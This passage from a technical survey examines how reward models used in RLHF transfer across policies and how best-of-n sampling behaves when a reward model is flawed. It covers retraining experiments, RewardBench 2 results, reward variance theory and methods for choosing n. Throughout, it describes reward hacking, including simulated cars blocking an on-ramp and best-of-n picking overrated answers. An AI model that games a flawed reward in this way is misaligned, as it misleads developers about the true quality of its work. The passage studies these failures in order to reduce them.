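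With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. McKinney and colleagues then trained an ensemble of five reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and gave the agent their average score. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its original counterpart.

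Averaging helps because the five models tend to make different errors in places without data. Suppose each model's errors follow a normal distribution, and an outside cell becomes more attractive than the inside room if its error exceeds 2 standard deviations. A single model would produce four or five such cells among 200 outside cells. If the five models' errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$ times smaller, and the chance of even one such cell is below 1 in 1,000. Real errors are partly shared, so the benefit would be smaller. The ensemble hardly affected the original agents, so a researcher who evaluated only those agents would have seen no reason to use it.

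These environments are much simpler than language tasks. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear function of the reward model's inputs, and McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies that work at this scale may not work at a larger one. In another grid world, of 10 by 10 cells, extra training of the original agent did no clear harm to new agents, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one beyond 400,000 steps, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions. So the effect isn't universal, and that measure didn't predict it.

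The test was also fairly mild. In HalfCheetah, the new agents used the same algorithm and settings as the original ones and differed only in their random starting point. Developers who reuse a reward model often want to change more than that.

In another respect the test was harsher than ordinary RLHF, because its policy started from random behavior. A language model usually starts as the fine-tuned model that wrote many of the labeled answers, so the reward model should be fairly accurate at first. Wolf and colleagues ran something close to this easier relearning test when they restarted policies from the original model in each round, and those policies improved from round to round.

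### Rewards that survived retraining

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, got better results from a reward that people had partly written by hand. Their method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the situation that follows. In their traffic simulation, for example, the hand-written reward is the average speed of the cars. An agent can raise it by having self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so that nobody else can join the highway. The correction $g$ should remove the reward for blocking the ramp and leave the rest mostly alone.

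Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in all three simulated environments tested: traffic, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and pandemic restrictions. Training for longer than during the repair did not worsen the results in the traffic simulation and improved them in the pandemic simulation. In the insulin simulation, much longer training eventually made the policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for about as many steps as policies were trained for during the repair.

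Two features of the method might explain why it did better than McKinney and colleagues' reward models. The hand-written part of the reward still guides a new agent in situations that no comparison covers. The comparisons also set the current policy against a separate, often mediocre, reference policy, so the data don't consist only of good behavior. The retraining test didn't isolate either feature, and it used only three seeds and simulated labels. The failure with insulin also shows that a reward model can pass a relearning test of one length and still fail in a longer run.

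### Language models with different origins

For language models, the clearest evidence of trouble comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would succeed on about 73% of these prompts if its errors were independent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group has several correct answers per question, which a reward model should score above all the wrong ones, without large gaps among the correct ones.

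Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models and used 17 of them to train the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it with DPO instead, on the preference data used for most of these reward models, raised the average to 60.3.

| Reward model's starting network | Preference data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
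|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Includes the Tülu data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu data, deliberately bad models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Only data with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Includes the Tülu data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The highest-scoring one left the policy at 54.5, about the same as the 54.2 it reached with a deliberately bad reward model that did worse than guessing. Among the nine Tülu-based reward models in the first row, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points, with practically no effect on the policy.

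The reward model's starting network seems to matter on its own. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 when trained with two Tülu-based reward models, and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. The two starting networks, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues avoided reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, because these are harder to use in training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with less closely related models.

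It isn't clear why the Llama-based reward models failed. They were better than all the others at picking the best of 16 answers from the untrained Tülu policy, so the problem probably arose later, as the policy changed. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models ranked answers from their own starting network, or a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. Training might therefore have pushed the Tülu policy toward features of Llama's answers that don't improve test results, but Malik and colleagues didn't check this. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

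The experiment also used the same Tülu policy in every run, so these three reward models might have been poor for training a Llama policy as well. Training a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model would show whether the Llama-based ones are generally weak or just mismatched with the Tülu policy.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the preference data and training settings behind a high-scoring reward model instead of its trained weights. A developer would train a new reward model, starting from a network in the policy's own lineage and including prompts like those in the policy's planned training run. This would not necessarily require new human labels.

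### Accurate scores with little signal

A reward model can also rank one policy's answers correctly and still train that policy slowly, because the scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers a policy gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

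Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while reward variance depends on how much higher.

The size of the gap matters because of how reinforcement learning updates a policy. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Leaving out the KL penalty, training changes this number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

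where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. If every answer that the policy is likely to write scores close to the average, hardly anything changes.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 0.60, 0.98 and 1.00. Policy A writes each of the two worst answers half the time, and policy B writes each of the two best half the time. Both could gain half a point of true quality by always choosing the better of their two answers. But policy A's answers differ in score by 0.60, which gives a reward variance of 0.09, while policy B's differ by only 0.02, which gives a variance of 0.0001. Because its score gap is 30 times smaller, policy B needs 30 times as long to make the same shift.

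Multiplying the scores by 30 would help policy B in this example, where the reward model makes no errors. In practice, it would also magnify any errors of about 0.02 that had been too small to matter.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. This bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

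The best reward model can provably depend on the policy. In the proof, there are two excellent answers. The first reward model gives a high score only to the first answer, and the second gives a high score only to the second. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and can take arbitrarily long with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer but almost never the first. The proof assumes that each answer has its own parameter and that training uses exact gradients, whereas real language models share parameters across answers and are trained with gradients estimated from samples.

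In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The preference pairs contained the policy's own answers for some prompts and other models' answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for the rest. A larger reward model served as the true reward.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
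|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A reward model taken from another project is most like the one in the last row, which was trained on none of this policy's answers. Its scores for those answers were the least accurate and the closest together, yet it would have ranked first on a benchmark of UltraFeedback answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

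They also made a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing the ranking. It raised the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of them designed to be slow, so they don't show how strong the relationship is in general. High variance isn't enough by itself, since a less accurate reward model that improves a policy quickly at first may lower its true quality if training continues.

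Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, two of them built on Google's Gemma models. Which reward model raised true quality the most depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and it produced the largest gains in its own score but not the largest gains in true quality.

### Errors that harm one policy and spare another

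Whether a scoring error is harmful also depends on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

Some reward model errors do little harm. If an answer already scores below the policy's average, training makes it less likely, and an error in how far below changes little. An error also has almost no effect at first if the policy rarely produces the answer, because the update is proportional to the answer's probability. A reward model that overrates made-up citations could therefore harm a policy that invents them in 5% of its answers but be safe for one that never does.

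The second kind of error stays harmless only for a limited time. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the answer's initial probability must be exponentially smaller for longer runs. This is compatible with the earlier example in which a one-in-a-million answer took over the policy, because that example describes the optimum, which training may take a long time to reach, while the proof covers a fixed period of training.

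Other errors can help by keeping the policy away from mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Under the update rule, $\theta$ rises at a rate of 0.284 for the mediocre answer and only 0.016 for the best one. Once the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre answer, the reward variance is close to zero and progress stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, $\theta$ rises only for the best answer.

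This error helps because the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one. A policy that already often wrote the best answer would gain little from the error. Shang and colleagues also find that a mediocre answer may not hold the policy back if it resembles the best one, since training on either then raises the probability of both. Their theory covers a single prompt and a simplified policy with exact gradients.

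Researchers tested this in practice by training four language models, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 13 reward models each. Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would raise true quality most. They therefore defined a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the policy's own average. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Computing it requires sampling from the new policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run. But no accuracy measure in the study could reliably replace a trial run with that policy.

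### Where transfer works

In most successful cases, the second policy is close to the first. Two of the reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment started from the final version of Tülu 3, after its reinforcement learning. They trained the earlier fine-tuned version to scores of 59.8 and 59.9, as high as those from most reward models that started from the fine-tuned version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models likewise improved policies of two sizes before overoptimization began.

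Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, make a theoretical case for a more cautious kind of reuse. They consider a developer who has several old reward models of unknown quality and wants to train a policy with as few new human labels as possible. The developer uses the old models to help choose which answers to label, then trains the final policy on the new labels.

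Their argument relies on the KL penalty. They measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. This is the same quantity as $1+\chi^2$ in Tang and colleagues' bound, with $\pi^*$ as the new distribution and $\pi$ as the old one. If it is small, answers sampled from $\pi$ include enough of what the best policy would write, and labels on them are informative. Huang and colleagues prove that

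$$\mathrm{Cov} \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{\Delta}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(z) = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\Delta$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalized objective. A policy that does nearly as well as the best one must therefore also cover it well.

Without the penalty, this would be false. If one answer has a slightly higher reward than another, a policy that always writes the second is nearly optimal. But it never writes the first, so no number of labels on its answers would show that the first is better.

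The developer can therefore train one policy on each old reward model, use the new human labels to estimate how good each policy is, and collect answers from the best one. This makes early learning more efficient if at least one of the old reward models is good, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which one. The candidates also include a policy trained on the new labels gathered so far, which the algorithm eventually chooses if all the old reward models are poor. In the long run, the average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so 100 times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth.

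This guarantee weakens sharply as $\beta$ falls. With $R = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.1, the upper bound on Cov is about 1.9. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the bound to about 485 million. The true value may be far lower, but the theory gives little assurance for runs with a weak penalty.

For practical use, Huang and colleagues replace the estimated values with win rates against the policy in training, which take much less computation. They report that this version worked when they fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google language models, to write summaries. The method can also supply answers for DPO and similar methods, so the final policy doesn't have to train on the old reward model's scores.

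## How well does a reused reward model choose the best of several answers?

A reward model that trains a policy badly can still choose well among that policy's answers, as the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment did. Best-of-*n* sampling uses a reward model only for choosing. It returns the highest-scoring of the $n$ answers that the policy writes to a prompt:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{i \le n}\, r(x, y_i).$$

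Choosing the best of several answers doesn't change the policy's weights, so it works with any policy that a developer can sample from. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's assistant to its own users' feedback. The manufacturer can't retrain the assistant, but it can request several answers and choose one. It can also switch to a better reward model at any time, and the change takes effect with the next answer.

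### How far best-of-*n* moves the answers

Choosing by score makes some answers more common and others rarer, so best-of-*n* has a KL divergence from the original policy even though nobody has trained it. To calculate this, rank all the policy's possible answers by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any rank $u$. The best of $n$ is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as a single answer to fall at rank $u$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-*n* returns gives

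$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$.

This formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The formula can overestimate because the same answer can come up more than once. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, best-of-*n* can at most return the better one every time. That is a move of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. The formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 samples and keeps growing as *n* increases.

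The formula is accurate when repeated answers are unlikely. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's value is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n=64$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, this bound is 0.008 nats. Long answers usually have probabilities this low, unlike one-word answers.

Best-of-*n* also can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. In the earlier example, the original policy wrote an overrated 300-word answer once in a million attempts, and the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty wrote it 99.8% of the time. Best-of-16 would return it at most 16 times in a million. This limit is much of the reason a flawed reward model is safer for choosing answers than for training.

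When the reward model's own scores decide the winner, best-of-*n* beats a fresh answer from the same policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because the fresh answer is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all $n+1$. This maximum is 80% for $n=4$, 94% for $n=16$ and 98.5% for $n=64$. Going from 16 to 64 answers quadruples the computation but raises the maximum by less than 5 percentage points.

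### What it costs compared with training

Training uses a large amount of compute once, while best-of-*n* uses a smaller amount on every prompt. The training run described at the start generates and scores 5.12 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers per prompt, so it reaches 5.12 million extra answers after about 340,000 prompts. (This comparison leaves out the compute that training uses for policy updates.) Best-of-*n* therefore takes little compute for an experiment or a rarely used tool, but a lot for an assistant with millions of users. The policy can write the $n$ answers in parallel, so users don't have to wait $n$ times as long.

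A variant of best-of-n sampling generates several versions of the next block of text, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally reaches similar tradeoffs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. But it needs a model that can score unfinished answers, and an ordinary reward model is trained only on complete ones.

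### Why the highest score tends to be too high

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item the most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same "winner's curse" in best-of-*n*. Suppose a policy's answers are all equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 4 scores is then about 1.0 too high on average, the highest of 16 about 1.8, and the highest of 64 about 2.3. These errors do no harm when the answers are equally good, but they do when the most overrated answers are also worse.

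For example, suppose 79% of a policy's answers to a prompt are mediocre, with a true quality of 0.5, and 20% are good, with a true quality of 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, with a true quality of 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 2. Best-of-*n* returns a worthless answer whenever the sample contains one.

| $n$ | Overrated answer returned | Average score | Average true quality |
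|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 10% | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | 0.08 |

At first, sampling more answers mainly makes it more likely that one of them is good. By $n=11$ the sample almost always contains a good answer, and sampling more after that mainly makes it more likely to find one that the reward model overrates. The chosen answer's score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

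Real systems show the same pattern. Schweisthal and colleagues used a public reward model to choose among up to 512 answers to each of 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For all three language models they tested, the average score kept rising with the number of answers, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

### Is there a better way to choose?

Researchers disagree about whether taking the highest score is the best use of a flawed reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it isn't. They measure success by the average true reward, and the reward model's quality by its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ over the original policy's answers. With enough samples, the shortfall of best-of-*n* compared with a better policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

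$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible reward and $C$ is the coverage measure from the previous section, which is small if the original policy often writes what the better policy would write. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because good answers become easier to find. The second term grows, because best-of-*n* can make an inaccurately scored answer up to $n$ times as common.

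With the best choice of $n$, the shortfall of best-of-*n* is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-*n* can do no better, while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-*n* and 0.001 for the best possible method.

The problem is that $n$ does two jobs. A developer has to raise it to find better answers and lower it to avoid overrated ones. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It gives each sampled answer the weight

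$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where the developer sets $\beta$ and the algorithm chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the answers one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Because the weight grows only in proportion to the score above the threshold, a rare answer stays fairly rare no matter how many samples the developer draws.

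In the example above, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a threshold of about 0.57. Mediocre answers get no weight, good ones get 4.3 and overrated ones get 14.3. The method returns a good answer 86% of the time and an overrated one 14% of the time, so average quality is 0.86, about the same as best-of-*n* achieves with the ideal $n$ of 11. Unlike with best-of-*n*, average quality stays at that level with 1,000 samples or a million. With $\beta = 0.01$, however, only the overrated answers have any weight, and given enough samples the method returns one almost every time. A method that doesn't get worse with more samples can therefore still favor overrated answers.

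In tests with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic method helped most when the reward model was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-*n*) reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model on that benchmark, accuracy rose by 13.1% with best-of-*n* and 12.4% with the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-*n*.

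Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion. (Block co-wrote both papers.) They prove that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the goal is a high win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats one from the original policy.

The results are compatible because the goals differ. A win rate measures how often an answer is better, not by how much. Suppose best-of-*n* improves the answer by 1 point on 95% of prompts and makes it 100 points worse on the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but average quality falls by about 4 points. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare answers with large differences in reward, and such answers hardly affect a win rate.

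The papers also measure the reward model's errors differently. Sriraman and Block count how often it ranks two of the policy's answers in the wrong order. Doubling every score changes neither this error nor best-of-*n*'s choices, but it can make the squared error very large. Since preference pairs determine only differences between scores, counting wrong rankings is closer to how developers train and test reward models. But a low ranking error can't guarantee a high average reward, because it doesn't measure how bad the mistakes are.

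When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average reward amount to the same goal, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-*n* is close to optimal. That may explain the small differences in Huang and colleagues' experiments, all of which graded answers as right or wrong. The papers' disagreement matters for open-ended tasks, where win rate is a reasonable goal if bad answers are merely disappointing. If a rare bad answer could be dangerous, average reward and Huang and colleagues' warning are better guides.

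Sriraman and Block agree that too large an $n$ leads to reward hacking, and propose a simple variant to prevent it. The developer samples many answers, keeps the top $1/M$ of them by score, and returns one of those at random. With $M=16$ and 1,600 samples, the user gets a random answer from the top 100. Drawing more samples only makes the cutoff more precise, so performance doesn't fall.

In the example, this variant with $M=5$ gives an average quality of 0.95, higher than any choice of $n$ gives, because the top fifth of answers has 19 good ones for every overrated one. With $M=100$, however, the top 1% contains only overrated answers, so the developer has to tune $M$ instead of $n$. Sriraman and Block report no experiments of their own, and they expect ordinary best-of-*n* to remain the standard method where a decline at large $n$ isn't a concern.

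Their guarantee is also weaker when answers are compared with another model's, as on many public leaderboards. The error term then grows by a factor of $L$, the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any answer. This ratio can be extremely large for long answers.

### Choosing *n* and softening the choice

Khalaf and colleagues developed a method called HedgeTune for finding the best $n$. It needs a sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and true quality ratings, perhaps from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. The method converts the scores to ranks between 0 and 1 and estimates the true quality $q(u)$ at each rank. Since the best of $n$ falls at rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, the same sample predicts the average quality for every $n$. The peak is where the slope is zero:

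$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, which would make the peak easy to find. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose an answer is good if its score is in the top 0.03%, or in the top 30% but not the top 3%, and bad otherwise. The chosen answer is then good 27% of the time for $n=1$, 71% for $n=10$, 26% for $n=1{,}000$ and almost 100% for $n=100{,}000$. The theorem holds if quality turns only once as the score rises, as in the earlier table. A developer who isn't sure of this should check a range of values of $n$ instead of solving for a single one.

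The developer can also use soft best-of-*n*, which returns answer $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. With $\lambda = 0$ it picks uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. Suppose a sample of 64 from the example contains 1 overrated answer, 13 good ones and 50 mediocre ones. Best-of-*n* always returns the overrated one. With $\lambda = 2$, soft selection returns it 19% of the time, a good answer 34% of the time and a mediocre one 47% of the time. Soft selection returns the overrated answer less often but loses much of the benefit of the accurate scores, because it can't distinguish high scores that are wrong from those that are right.

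Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They altered the scores so that the reward model was right about most answers but ranked the top ones in reverse. When only the top 5% were affected, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* from around $n=50$ onward. About 92% of random sets of 50 answers contain at least one from the top 5%. The experiment shows that softening can help, but it doesn't measure how much softening would help with a typical reward model, because the researchers introduced the error themselves.

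The experiments also included small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. Wherever a decline occurred, a good choice of $n$ or $\lambda$ avoided it. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means not using it.

Another of their methods draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its answers come within 0.007 nats of the policy that is optimal under the KL-penalized objective and has the same average score. A developer could therefore use it to preview the result of a training run before starting it. But the preview is practical only when training would keep the policy close to its starting point, because imitating a policy 10 nats away would take around 60,000 samples per prompt. Reinforcement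 learning can move a policy much further than that.

Schweisthal and colleagues' method needs only one rated answer per prompt, such as the one a user saw, whereas HedgeTune needs a true quality rating for every answer in its sample. They weight each logged answer by how much more often best-of-*n* would have returned it than a single draw from the policy would, which is the ratio $n u^{n-1}$ again. For $n=16$, an answer that outscores 90% of the policy's answers has a weight of 3.3, and a median answer has a weight of 0.0005. The developer can estimate $u$, the share of the policy's answers that score lower, by sampling more answers, without knowing any answer's probability. The weights also never exceed $n$, while those in Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting method could reach the millions.

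For large $n$, almost all the weight falls on a few logged answers, so the estimates become noisy and an $n$ may look best only by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for the improvement at each $n$ and choose the $n$ with the highest lower limit. If no lower limit is above zero, the developer stays with a single answer. With enough data, this rule has a high probability of doing no worse than the original policy.

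### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the least trustworthy scores, whereas changing $n$ or $\lambda$ treats all high scores alike. They train a small network on typical answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for answers similar to its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The developer subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

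Training the network requires prompts but no human labels. In the length example, the penalty could stop a 300-word answer from winning even though no labeled pair contains one. Reweighting the old labels could not do this. The penalty doesn't catch an overrated answer that looks ordinary, and it lowers the score of an answer that is unusual because it is excellent.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the network only on GSM8K, so the harder math problems of MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard tested it on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and at $n=512$.

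| Choice based on | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at $n=512$ by almost 10 percentage points and the best result by about 3. On the other two benchmarks, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. These results are good evidence for the penalty but poor evidence for reusing this reward model, since including it made the choice of answers worse on those two benchmarks.

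Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place and put a short, correct, properly formatted answer first. The method suits problems with a fixed format and one right answer. Good answers vary much more when the task is to write a poem or give advice, so familiarity may predict quality less well there.

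The design of the small network also matters. Versions that were better at predicting the reward model's internal representations chose worse answers, probably because they also predicted the representations of unusual answers well. Predicting the output of a random network instead, a standard technique for detecting novelty, hardly helped, so the reward model's internal representations seem useful even where its scores are not.

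### A test with robots

When the answers are robot movements, choosing the wrong one can have physical consequences. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a policy that turns camera images and instructions into short sequences of movements. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 sequences, and a simulator predicted the results and scored them for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate, for example by misplacing objects by around 10 centimeters. The scorer was not a learned reward model, but the selection problem is the same.

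Across 60 simulated task settings, choosing from 75 candidates with an inaccurate scorer was still slightly better than taking the first one. The robot completed the task safely in 47.0% of attempts instead of 43.8%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate scorer. But the inaccurate scorer lost most of the reduction in safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% rather than to 4.5%. On some tasks, more candidates made the results much worse. When the robot handed over a soda can, the safe completion rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, although this was one of the most extreme cases and involved only ten attempts per setting.

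Khattar and colleagues then counted the unsafe movements that the scorer had predicted to be safe. In one test, they used a stricter rule that discarded every candidate with a predicted violation before choosing. The number of decisions with a missed violation still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the same predictions could have caught these violations, because the scorer had predicted that the movements were safe.

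With soft selection at the best setting for each kind of error, safe completion rose by about 4 percentage points for two kinds and about 1 point for the third. Each setting had 600 attempts, so even a 4-point difference could be due to chance. No single setting was best for every kind of error. Changing the relative weight of safety and progress helped with one group of tasks but worsened results for one of the other kinds of error.

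### Training the next policy on the winners

A developer can avoid generating $n$ answers for every prompt by fine-tuning the policy on the answers the reward model scored highest. Llama 2's developers did this, and Beirami and colleagues list several later methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ directly. The new policy's first answer should then be about as good as the best of $n$ answers from the old one.

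The trained policy also learns to write the overrated answers. In the example, the original policy writes a worthless answer 1% of the time, but these answers make up 15% of the training data chosen by best-of-16. If the developer trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as Swamy and colleagues did with online DPO, the worthless answers are labeled as the better ones.

Repeating the procedure with the same reward model makes the errors grow quickly. If each new policy imitates the winners perfectly, two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-256, because each round raises the cumulative distribution of ranks to the 16th power. In the example, average quality is 0.84 after the first round and 0.08 after the second. Best-of-*n* limits drift within each round, but several rounds together can drift as far as reinforcement learning.

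The errors are also harder to undo after fine-tuning, because the flaw is then in the policy's weights and the developer has to train again from an earlier version. When a developer uses best-of-*n* only to choose answers, replacing the flawed reward model solves the problem immediately.

Collecting new labels between rounds can prevent this, and the error is easier to find after the first round. More than a quarter of pairs from the fine-tuned policy include a worthless answer, compared with only 2% of pairs from the original policy. A reward model retrained on comparisons from the fine-tuned policy is much more likely to learn to score such answers correctly before the second round.

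## How does a reward model give finer control over behavior?

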